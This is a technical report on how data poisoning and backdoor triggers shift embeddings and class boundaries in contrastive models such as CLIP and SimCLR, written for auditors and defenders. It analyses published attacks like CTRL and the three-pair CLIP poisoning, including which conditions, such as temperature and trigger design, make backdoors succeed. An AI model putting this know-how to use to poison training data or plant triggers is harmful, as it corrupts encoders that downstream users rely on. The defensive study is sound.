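# How data poisoning shifts representations and decision boundaries in contrastive learning models

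## What a contrastive model learns and where its class boundaries come from

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on data without class labels. The network learns to give related inputs similar vectors and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones, and other people then use those vectors to build classifiers, search engines and larger AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training set so that the trained model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Contrastive models are vulnerable because many of them train on huge collections scraped from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) got a model to misclassify a chosen photograph in about 40 percent of attempts by planting three image–caption pairs among three million.

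The model in that experiment trained without a list of classes. To understand how three pairs could still change a classification, we need to know how training changes the vectors and when classes are introduced.

### Encoders, embeddings and pairs

An encoder is the network that turns an input into a vector. The vector is the input's embedding, also called its representation. Write $f$ for the encoder and $f(x)$ for the embedding of an image $x$. Contrastive methods compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

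$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most methods scale every embedding to length one, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is then their dot product $u^\top v$, and the squared distance between them is $2-2u^\top v$, so more similar embeddings are closer together.

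Contrastive training pulls the items in a positive pair together and pushes the items in a negative pair apart. A positive pair is two altered views of one image, or an image and its caption. A negative pair is two items from different training examples. Nobody checks that these items differ in content, so if a batch holds two photographs of dogs, training pushes them apart too.

### The InfoNCE loss

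The usual training objective is InfoNCE, which got its name in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Take one embedding $u$ (the anchor), the embedding $v_0$ of its positive partner, and the embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of $K$ negatives, all of length one. The loss for this anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(u^\top v_0/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp(u^\top v_i/\tau)}$$

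where $\tau>0$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similarities, and the sum runs over the partner and all $K$ negatives. Training lowers the average of this loss over many anchors. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, the paper behind the method MoCo, read it as the loss of a classifier with $K+1$ options that tries to pick out the partner. So pre-training does involve a kind of classification, but the options are individual training examples, and they change from batch to batch. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still gives the same definition as the widely used one.

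Suppose the anchor has similarity 0.6 with its partner and 0.2 with each of 1,000 negatives, and $\tau$ is 0.07, as in MoCo. The partner's term in the sum is then about 303 times as large as each negative's, so it makes up 303/1,303 of the total, or 23 percent, and the loss is 1.46. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.8, its share rises to 84 percent and the loss drops to 0.17.

The same shares determine how hard each item pulls or pushes. Write $p_i$ for the share of item $i$. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, who introduced the method SimCLR, give the direction in which the loss drives the anchor:

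$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-p_0)\,v_0-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,v_i\Big]$$

The partner attracts the anchor with weight $1-p_0$, which in the example falls from 0.77 to 0.16 as the pair comes together. Each negative repels the anchor with weight $p_i$, so the negatives nearest to the anchor repel it most. A pair that already matches well hardly moves the embeddings, but a photograph with a false caption moves them more because it starts out matching badly.

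### Where the positive pairs come from

In image-only training, the trainer's software makes the pairs. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and produces two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two views of one image form the positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch are its negatives. The largest batch that Chen and colleagues tried gave 16,382 negatives per pair. MoCo also uses two random views, but it takes its negatives from a queue of embeddings from recent batches, so their number does not depend on the batch size. A second encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, computes the queued embeddings. It changes slowly, so old and new embeddings stay comparable.

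The choice of alterations matters. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind, the network matched partners almost perfectly but produced poor embeddings. They suspected that it could match two crops of one photograph by colour alone, because such crops tend to share a colour distribution. Stronger colour distortion makes that harder, and increasing it from one eighth to full strength raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the embeddings from 59.6 to 63.2 percent. The same change lowered the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network from 77.0 to 75.7 percent. Training with InfoNCE only requires the network to find the partner, so it can use any feature that both views share, including a pattern somebody has planted.

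Image–text training takes its pairs from the data. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenAI collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and trained an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ that share one embedding space. Each batch holds $N=32{,}768$ pairs. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ wrong ones, using InfoNCE to match images to captions and captions to images. The temperature starts at 0.07, and training adjusts it along with the encoder weights.

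For a poisoner, the main difference between the two families is whether training uses captions. Whoever writes an image's caption on a web page decides what CLIP will pull the image towards. With SimCLR or MoCo, an outsider can work only through the content of the images. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) note in *PoisonedEncoder* that the attack by Carlini and Terzis needs text and so cannot be used against an image-only encoder.

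Several popular methods depart from InfoNCE. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, replaces the softmax with a sigmoid loss that scores each pair separately. *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026) credits this change with better performance and more efficient training. The arithmetic of shares above does not apply exactly to SigLIP, though its loss still attracts true pairs and repels false ones. BYOL, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), and SimSiam, from Chen and He's *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), have no explicit negatives. An encoder trained only to make positive pairs agree could succeed by giving every input the same vector. Chen and He found that SimSiam needs a "stop-gradient" to prevent this, which treats one view's embedding as a fixed target at each step so that only the other side adjusts. BYOL and SimSiam are not strictly contrastive, but they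 rely on the same positive pairs, and researchers usually study them alongside contrastive methods. For example, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) poisoned SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL side by side in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe what InfoNCE does to the embeddings as a whole. Alignment is the closeness of positive pairs, and uniformity is the even spread of all embeddings over the sphere. They measure both with losses, so lower is better:

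$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{pos}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim \text{data}}\;e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positive pairs in the left-hand loss and over independently drawn inputs in the right-hand loss. The positive constants $\alpha$ and $t$ set how strongly distance affects the losses. The right-hand loss is large when unrelated inputs often land near each other, and only a perfectly even spread minimises it.

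Their theorem says that, as the number of negatives $K$ grows, the average InfoNCE loss minus $\log K$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{pos}}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $x^-$ is an independently drawn input. The left term is as low as it can go exactly when positive partners coincide. A perfectly even spread minimises the right term, provided some encoder can achieve it. The gap between the real loss and this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

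On a finite dataset the two aims conflict. Full alignment puts all views of one image on a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly, so every real encoder is a compromise. The theorem also concerns only the best possible encoder among all functions. It does not describe how a particular network changes over a limited number of training steps, or predict the effect of one false pair among millions. Its terms are still useful for describing poisoning. Alignment pulls the two members of a poisoned pair together, and the pressure to spread representations out opposes that pull.

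Neither term uses class labels, but class structure still appears because images of the same kind of thing tend to end up near each other. Carlini and Terzis checked this on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the similarity of two images' embeddings predicts how likely they are to share a label.

The tendency can also break down without an attacker. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-rays, where a report that finds no fluid around the lungs is true of many other patients in the same batch. If $m$ texts in a batch fit an image equally well, an encoder that uses only medical meaning can assign the paired report a probability of at most $1/m$, so its loss cannot drop below $\log m$. To reduce the loss further, it has to use something that distinguishes the paired report,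 such as its wording or a marker in the image. In the paper's experiments, the model's ability to recognise findings rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling. The accuracy of its heat maps in locating enlarged hearts fell from 0.394 to 0.213. CLIP is less affected because web captions overlap much less. Even so, an auditor should not treat a falling loss as evidence that a model is sound, or a late drop in accuracy as evidence of poisoning.

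### Adding a classifier

Contrastive pre-training arranges representations in clusters on a sphere but does not define class boundaries. Those depend on a list of classes and a rule for choosing among them, which someone supplies after pre-training.

The zero-shot classifier needs no labelled images. Its builder writes a short text for each class $c$, and the text encoder turns it into an embedding $w_c$. A new image goes to the class whose text is most similar to it:

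$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\; f(x)^\top w_c$$

The boundary between classes $a$ and $b$ is where their scores are equal, $f(x)^\top(w_a-w_b)=0$. It is a flat cut through the centre of the sphere, midway between the two text embeddings. Radford and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary linear classifier with unit-length inputs and weights and no bias term. Its weights come from the text encoder, so rewording the class texts moves the boundary. Better wording, combined with averaging over 80 phrasings per class, raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost five percentage points without changing the image encoder.

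The margin between two classes can be small even when the classifier is confident. Suppose an image has similarity 0.27 with the text for "dog" and 0.24 with the text for "cat". At the largest scaling that CLIP's training allows, which multiplies similarities by 100, a classifier choosing between the two labels gives "dog" a probability of 95 percent. The prediction changes to "cat" if the difference between the similarities shifts by slightly more than 0.03 in that direction.

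A linear probe does use labelled images. Its builder freezes the encoder, computes an embedding $h$ for each labelled image and fits a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ per class. The prediction is the class with the highest $w_c^\top h+b_c$, and the boundary between $a$ and $b$ is

$$(w_a-w_b)^\top h+(b_a-b_b)=0$$

This is also a flat cut, but fitting can tilt it and shift it off centre to suit the labelled data. Wang and Isola observe that a tightly clustered class occupies a cap on the sphere, and a flat cut can separate a cap from the rest of the sphere.

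When training an image-only encoder, SimCLR places a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the loss, and discards it after training. In the standard set-up, the loss uses the head's 128-number output, while the probe reads the encoder's 2,048-number output without normalizing its length. The same change may differ in size between the two vectors, so an auditor has to know which one a result refers to.

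Zero-shot classifiers and linear probes on the same encoder can disagree, so one may misclassify a poisoned input that the other classifies correctly. Across the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, zero-shot accuracy was mostly 10 to 25 percentage points lower than that of a probe trained on all the labels, although the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.82. Poisoning may also move a zero-shot classifier's boundary, because the text encoder learned from the same poisoned pairs. Some builders fine-tune the encoder instead of freezing it, which changes the embeddings again.

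### Three kinds of poisoning, and how to measure them

Targeted poisoning aims to make a model misclassify one chosen input, such as a particular photograph, without altering that input. The attacker also chooses the wrong class, called the target class. A backdoor makes the model assign any input containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, to the target class, while the model still classifies inputs without the trigger correctly. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy over the whole test set or large parts of it.

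All of these act before or during training. An evasion attack, as the US standards body NIST (2025) uses the term, alters the input at test time and leaves the model unchanged. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker has to plant examples in the training data and then show the model the trigger at test time.

Results come in a few measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class.
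- Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. It means something only next to the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model trained in the same way.
- Poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of the training set. The absolute number is a separate figure, and the two can tell different stories.

Attack success rates measure different things for backdoors and targeted poisoning. For a backdoor, Li and colleagues train a model and count the triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one of their attacks reached 98.3 percent, with clean accuracy at 82.1 percent. Targeted poisoning may attack only one input per model, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted those that misclassified the chosen image in the intended way. Their 40 percent is the chance that an attack works, not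 the share of images at risk. The success rate expected from guessing also depends on the number of classes, and is about 10 percent with ten balanced classes and 0.1 percent with a thousand.

An attack's success rate means little without its poisoning rate. Li and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the training data by default, ten thousand times the rate in the three-pair case. In a training set the size of CLIP's, 1 percent would be four million images. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), a review of the field, lists the success rate of Carlini and Terzis's attack as above 90 percent, but the original paper gives 50 percent for a backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent.

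Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of poisoning because only indiscriminate poisoning necessarily lowers it. Misclassifying one photograph in a test set of 50,000 changes accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, and none of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned showed a statistically significant loss.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The threat model assumes an attacker with modest powers. The attacker publishes images, or images with captions, where a web crawler will find them, and a limited number get into the training set. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the rest of the training data, the encoder's architecture or the loss, but does have some ordinary images of the target class. Carlini and Terzis assume that the attacker has no access to the labelled data or training procedure of any classifier later built on the encoder. The attacker can influence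 where an embedding lands but does not choose the classifier's boundary, so success depends partly on where that boundary falls.

Tampering with the training process, or with a model's weights before release, is a different threat from data poisoning and is outside the scope of this report. An attacker with that access can adjust the encoder directly instead of relying on training to change it, so success rates from such experiments are a poor guide to how well planted web pages work. The literature does not always separate the two threats. Kuniyilh and Machacy's review also covers federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and a malicious participant can manipulate its own training objective as well as its data.

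### Where these encoders are in use

In late 2026, contrastive encoders are mostly used as components of larger systems. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe the dominant design for language models that accept images as a pre-trained encoder, often CLIP or SigLIP, attached to a text model. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling are recent exceptions that have no pre-trained encoder. Results from classifiers do not automatically apply to systems with this design, because the language model may receive many vectors per image, one for each patch, and learns its own way of using them. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 70 encoders with three language models and found that linear-probe accuracy predicted the combined system's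 performance only moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59.

In medicine, Gao and colleagues describe CLIP-style training as widely used for X-ray, CT and MRI images, and *Multimodal AI in Healthcare* (2026) covers specialised models such as BiomedCLIP. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tests linear probes on frozen CLIP and SigLIP encoders for spotting attempts to fool face recognition. Image search ranks results by embedding similarity and uses no class boundary, so a displaced embedding shows up as a wrong search result.

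### An auditor's questions

Someone who trains or audits such an encoder has to work through roughly the following, in this order:

1. If somebody plants an example, which embeddings move, and in what direction?
2. When does a moved embedding lead to a wrong classification, and under which classifier?
3. What would planted image–caption pairs look like among millions of honest ones?
4. What is there to inspect when the data are images without captions?
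5. Has poisoning damaged whole classes or groups, beyond any chosen input?
6. How many poisoned examples are enough, given the size of the dataset?
7. With only the trained encoder in hand, which tests would reveal a problem?
8. What does it take to remove the poisoned data and repair the encoder, and how much clean accuracy does the repair cost?
9. Which of the answers rest on good evidence, and which on a few small experiments?

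## Predicting how a poisoned example changes the embedding space

A poisoned example changes the embeddings through the same kind of gradient as a clean one. This gradient gives the exact direction in which one embedding moves in one training step. Predicting how a whole network behaves requires further assumptions, and some of the published ones are less well supported than they appear.

### The pull on one embedding

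The direction in which InfoNCE drives an anchor $u$, given earlier, follows from splitting the logarithm in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{u^\top v_0}{\tau}+\log\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp\!\Big(\frac{u^\top v_i}{\tau}\Big)$$

The left term has the derivative $-v_0/\tau$ with respect to $u$, and the derivative of the logarithm is the average of the vectors $v_i/\tau$ weighted by the shares $p_i$. Training moves $u$ against the gradient. The partner $v_0$ appears in both terms, so it pulls $u$ with weight $(1-p_0)/\tau$, while each negative pushes $u$ away with weight $p_i/\tau$. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the pull weight equals the sum of the push weights, because the shares add up to one.

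Suppose a batch holds 1,024 image–caption pairs, the temperature is 0.07, and all 1,023 negatives have similarity 0.1 with the anchor. A clean pair that the encoder has already learned might have similarity 0.8. Its term in the sum is then $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$ times as large as each negative's, so $p_0$ is about 0.956 and $1-p_0$ is about 0.044. A planted pair with an unrelated caption starts at similarity 0.1, the same as the negatives, so its $p_0$ is 1/1,024 and its $1-p_0$ is about 0.999. It therefore pulls about 22 times as hard as the clean pair.

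Constraining embeddings to a sphere widens this gap, because only the part of the pull that runs along the surface can turn an embedding. For a pair with similarity $s$, that part is a fraction $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ of the total pull. The fraction is 0.6 for the clean pair and 0.995 for the planted one, which raises the ratio to about 37.

The gap also depends heavily on the temperature. With the same negatives, the pull weight $1-p_0$ changes as follows:

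| Similarity of the pair | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.934 | 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.447 | 0.997 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.996 |

At a temperature of 0.07, a planted pair keeps most of its weight until its similarity passes 0.4, then loses it quickly. At 0.5, learned and unlearned pairs have almost the same weight, so the 22-fold difference disappears. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR at temperature 0.5 with batches of 512 images, which gives each view 1,022 negatives. Extra weight on badly matched pairs therefore cannot explain much of what they found. That explanation fits CLIP better, because CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07 and can fall to 0.01.

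Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views*, reach the same conclusion for a loss with a single negative. InfoNCE gives the largest gradients to positive pairs with low similarity. This speeds up training when those pairs are correct but difficult, and does harm when they are false. Their alternative loss, RINCE, has a setting that gives more weight to pairs that are already similar. This also reduces the weight of difficult correct pairs, because RINCE uses only similarity and can't distinguish them from false ones. An auditor who ranks training pairs by loss has the same problem, because a high loss can come from a false caption or an unusual photograph.

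### From one embedding to a whole network

The derivation treats $u$ as if training could move it freely. In fact every embedding comes out of the same network, so training can move one only by changing weights that all the others depend on. Write $J(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the embedding $f(x)$ with respect to the weights, and $g$ for the combined pull and push on a planted input $x$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\lambda$ then changes the embedding of another input $x'$ by approximately

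$$\Delta f(x')\approx\lambda\,J(x')\,J(x)^\top g$$

The product $J(x')J(x)^\top$ is large when the embeddings of the two inputs depend on the weights in similar ways. A planted pair should therefore affect its own image most, near-copies less, and unrelated photographs little. This is a first-order approximation, and common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, so the formula can suggest which embeddings will move most but not how far they will move.

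It also helps explain how a few planted pairs can have an effect among so many clean ones. Suppose a set of three million pairs contains three planted ones, and every clean pair pulls with the weight 0.044 from the example. In one pass through the data, the clean pulls add up to about 133,000 and the planted ones to about 3. If they all acted on the same embedding, the planted pairs would make no difference. But most clean images have little in common with the planted one, and their pulls point in many directions. If the planted pairs contain the exact photograph the attacker wants misclassified, they may provide nearly all the training that bears directly on it. This is a plausible explanation of Carlini and Terzis's three-pair result, but their 40 percent success rate can't be derived from it.

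Training on a false image-caption pair moves the image and caption embeddings toward each other, and the rest of the data determines which moves further. The words of an ordinary caption appear in many correctly matched pairs, which keep the text embedding from moving far. If the photograph appears nowhere else, its embedding should move more than the caption's. Copies of the photograph with correct captions would counteract this shift, so an estimate of the false caption's effect should account for the number of copies.

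### How training ties a trigger to a class

In image-only training, both views in a positive pair come from the same image, so an attacker who wants to link a trigger to a class needs images that contain both. In CTRL, an attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker plants target-class images with a trigger added.

To explain why this works, they assume that the encoder mixes the two ingredients linearly. Let $x$ be a clean target-class image, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the image that contains both. Then

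$$f(x_*)=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,f(r)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. A superscript plus marks the other view in the positive pair. Multiplying out the dot product of the two views gives three terms:

$$(1-\alpha)^2\,S_{\text{class}}+\alpha^2\,S_{\text{trigger}}+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $S_{\text{class}}=f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ compares the class content of the two views, and $S_{\text{trigger}}=f(r)^\top f(r^+)$ compares the trigger in one view with the trigger in the other. The sum $S_{\text{cross}}=f(r)^\top f(x^+)+f(x)^\top f(r^+)$ compares the trigger in each view with the class content of the other.

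The $(1-\alpha)^2$ term is ordinary alignment of class content. The $\alpha^2$ term aligns the trigger with itself, which requires the trigger to survive cropping and colour changes. The cross term grows when the trigger and the class content have similar embeddings, so training that raises it moves those embeddings closer together. Its coefficient $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ peaks at 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Because this coefficient multiplies both of the similarities that make up $S_{\text{cross}}$, the cross term then has half of the total weight, compared with 18 percent at $\alpha=0.1$.

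Linear mixing is a strong assumption. Li and colleagues expect it to hold approximately for encoders that show "linear mixability". They refer to mixup, a training method that blends images, but ordinary contrastive training does not blend images.

A more serious problem is that the expansion omits the division by vector length that cosine similarity requires. Suppose $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ are at right angles, neither changes between views, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The expansion then gives $0.64+0.04=0.68$, which wrongly suggests that the encoder could gain 0.32 by connecting trigger and class. The squared length of the mixed vector is also 0.68, so the cosine similarity between the two views is already exactly 1 and the encoder gains nothing from the connection.

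The pressure returns when the two views contain different mixtures. If the trigger has weight 0.1 in one view and 0.5 in the other, the cosine similarity is 0.78, and the encoder can raise it by bringing $f(r)$ closer to $f(x)$. In the extreme case, one view shows only class content and the other only the trigger, so alignment pulls the two directly together. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that random alterations can produce this case. To predict a suspicious image's effect, it is better to examine the views that the training software makes from it than the whole image.

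Li and colleagues also derive a lower bound for test images. Let $\tilde x_*$ be an image from another class with the trigger added, and let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the alignment of positive pairs may fall short of 1. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde x_*)^\top f(x)\big]\ge\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

The proof assumes that the two poisoned views have a dot product of at least $1-\epsilon$. No similarity in the expansion can exceed 1, so $f(r)^\top f(x)$ in the cross term must be at least $1-\epsilon/(2\alpha(1-\alpha))$. The proof then assumes that embeddings of different images are orthogonal on average, so the test image's own content contributes nothing on average and only the trigger's share $\alpha$ of the similarity remains.

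With $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.14 at $\alpha=0.2$, peaks at 0.55 near $\alpha=0.78$, and is below zero at $\alpha=0.95$. The peak is above $\alpha=0.5$ because a stronger trigger also makes up more of the test image's embedding.

The length problem affects this proof too. A weighted average of two vectors of length one is close to length one only if the vectors nearly coincide or one has almost all the weight. At an intermediate $\alpha$, the proof therefore assumes most of what the theorem concludes when it requires the unscaled mixture to have a dot product near 1 with its partner. The right-angle assumption is also too broad, because it would separate two genuine target-class images. A falling lower bound weakens the guarantee but does not prove that the actual similarity falls.

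The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Li and colleagues found that the overlap between triggered and target-class images first rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. They also compared SimCLR with a supervised network trained on poisoned data. The supervised network gave triggered images the target label but kept them in a separate cluster, while in SimCLR's embedding space they mixed with the target class. The comparison relies on two-dimensional t-SNE plots, which can distort distances, but it fits the difference in training. An attack on supervised training can attach the target label to triggered images directly, whereas an attack on contrastive training has no label to attach and has to change where the images are embedded.

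### The image's own content gets in the way

A backdoor has to work on images unrelated to the target class. If an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a ship, the encoder still detects a ship. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) use simple geometry to show why this limits an attack.

Let $d$ be the length-one embedding of a target-class image and $z$ the embedding of a triggered image before scaling to length one. Split $z$ into a part along $d$ and a part at right angles to it:

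$$z=(z^\top d)\,d+z_\perp \qquad\qquad \cos(z,d)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

where $a=z^\top d$ is the parallel part and $b=\|z_\perp\|$ is the length of the perpendicular part. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.954$, the cosine similarity is 0.30. Halving $b$ to 0.477 raises it to 0.53, although the embedding has not gained anything in the target direction. Doubling $a$ to 0.6 and leaving $b$ alone would have had exactly the same effect, because the cosine depends only on the ratio of the two parts. Removing the perpendicular part altogether would bring the cosine to 1.

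The perpendicular part holds everything the encoder still detects in the image besides the target direction, such as the ship, the water and the sky. A trigger that contributes a fixed amount along $d$ will therefore work better on a plain image than on one with strong content of its own. This content also limits poison made only from target-class images. The encoder learns to associate the trigger with the class, but it never sees a ship with a trigger during training, so it doesn't learn to ignore ships when the trigger is present.

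Chen, Gui and colleagues arrived at this explanation by studying attackers who control the training process. Such an attacker can add a loss term that pulls triggered images of all kinds directly towards target-class images. The derivatives of that term are proportional to

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}{\partial a}\propto-\frac{b^2}{(a^2+b^2)^{3/2}}\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}}{\partial (b^2)}\propto\frac{a}{2(a^2+b^2)^{3/2}}$$

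For positive $a$, training increases the parallel part, $a$, and shrinks the perpendicular part, $b$. In the example above, a small increase in $a$ lowers the loss about three times as much as an equal decrease in $b$. Once $a$ is larger than $b$, decreasing $b$ has the greater effect. The two parts can change independently only before scaling. After scaling, the embedding lies on the sphere $a^2+b^2=1$, so increasing one part shrinks the other.

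In their experiments, the embeddings of triggered images collapsed into fewer directions when the attacker had this control, as the geometry predicts. That case is not strictly data poisoning and serves here as an upper limit. A more relevant test used a CLIP model trained on 50,000 image–text pairs. When Chen, Gui and colleagues paired target-class captions with triggered images of unrelated things instead of triggered images of the target class, the attack success rate rose from 87 to 100 percent. This supports the explanation, since only the poison with unrelated images trains the encoder to ignore the rest of the picture. However, it is one comparison on a small training set, and they only hypothesize that earlier image-only attacks were weak because they lacked this effect.

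### Uniformity as a counterforce

The discussion so far has covered how poison pulls embeddings together, but the other half of the gradient pushes them apart. In a batch, a poisoned image is a negative for the other poisoned images and for genuine images of the target class, and the gradient pushes it away from them more strongly as it gets closer.

The size of this effect depends on the temperature. Suppose a poisoned view has 1,023 negatives. Ten belong to the target class, about as many as expected from a dataset with 100 balanced classes, and have similarity 0.7 with the view. The rest have similarity 0.1. Those ten images account for 98 percent of the total push from the negatives at temperature 0.07, but only about 3 percent at temperature 0.5.

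Wang and Liu found that, in clean training, encoders trained at low temperatures spread their embeddings more evenly and placed images of the same class farther apart. They call this the uniformity–tolerance dilemma, because good embeddings need to be spread out but also need to keep similar images close together. A low temperature also makes an attack harder. Poisoned images all contain the trigger, and the encoder can spread them out by giving less weight to the trigger and more to their individual features.

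A low temperature can help or hinder a poisoning attack, so lowering it does not necessarily make a model safer. In image–text training, a low temperature gives a false pair a stronger pull than the pairs the encoder has already learned. In image-only training, it also strengthens the push from the neighbours that a poisoned image is supposed to join.

Sun and colleagues tested directly whether contrastive training spreads poisoned images apart. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the data poisoned and tracked Wang and Isola's alignment and uniformity losses on the poisoned images alone throughout training. They compared two older attacks, one of them CTRL, with their own, which optimises the trigger against a simulated training run. The optimised trigger gave a lower alignment loss, meaning that views of the same poisoned image matched better, and a clearly higher uniformity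 loss, meaning that the poisoned images stayed bunched together. BYOL and SimSiam gave similar curves. Sun and colleagues suggest that images with their trigger resist being spread apart because the trigger varies from image to image.

The curves are consistent with the idea that an attack succeeds when its images align well and resist spreading. They do not isolate the cause, because the three attacks differ in more than their response to uniformity. Bunching could also result from a successful attack rather than cause it.

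Sun and colleagues report a better test, which changes the temperature while keeping the attack fixed. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10 percent, or chance level, at temperature 0.1, 12 percent at 0.2, 27 percent at 0.5 and 82 percent at 0.8, while clean accuracy stayed near 90 percent. This is the pattern we would expect from the counterforce. However, the table is weak evidence until someone repeats the test, because none of the four temperatures reproduces the 91 percent that the same paper reports elsewhere for this attack, dataset and training method, and the paper lists a temperature of 0.2 for a closely related experiment.

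Chen, Gui and colleagues tracked CorruptEncoder, an earlier image-only attack, during training on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its success rate reached 60 to 80 percent within the first 50 to 100 epochs (passes through the data), then often declined. They conjecture that uniformity gradually loosens the link between the trigger and the class. This is hard to confirm because the decline also appeared with BYOL, which has no explicit negatives to push embeddings apart. The decline also doesn't always happen. When Li and colleagues extended SimCLR training on CIFAR-10 from 600 to 1,000 epochs, CTRL's success rate stayed above 75 percent. An auditor's test of an intermediate checkpoint may therefore not hold for the final encoder, and longer training is no substitute for removing the poison.

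### What formal bounds prove

The arguments above explain the direction of an effect but not how large it can be. Zhao (2025), in *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise*, proves limits on how much damage a given share of poisoned examples can do in a simplified form of contrastive learning.

In Zhao's setting, the learner receives triplets $(x,y,z)$, each with a label that states whether $y$ or $z$ is closer to $x$. It uses these to learn a distance, and its error is the share of new triplets that this distance orders wrongly. The adversary knows the learning algorithm and sees the entire sample, then replaces some triplets of its choice. The number replaced is random and averages a share $\eta$ of the sample. Learning theorists call this "nasty noise".

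Zhao proves that when an adversary can replace a share $\eta$ of the triplets, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $2\eta$ with probability above one half, however large the sample. The proof uses two candidate distances that disagree on a single triplet, which appears with probability $2\eta$. The adversary flips that triplet's label half the time, which uses the full share $\eta$ it can replace. Both labels then appear equally often whichever distance is the true one, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of $2\eta$. For example, if the adversary replaces 1 percent of the triplets, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2 percent with probability above one half.

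More data can bring the error close to the floor. For $N$ items and an arbitrary distance, a sample size that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big(N^2+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

is enough to reach an error of $2\eta+\Delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one between embeddings with $d$ dimensions, the smaller of $Nd$ and $N^2$ replaces $N^2$. Zhao also shows that any learner needs a sample of at least the order of $\eta/\Delta^2+N^2/\Delta$ in the arbitrary case. So extra clean data reduces $\Delta$, but the floor falls only if the share of poison does.

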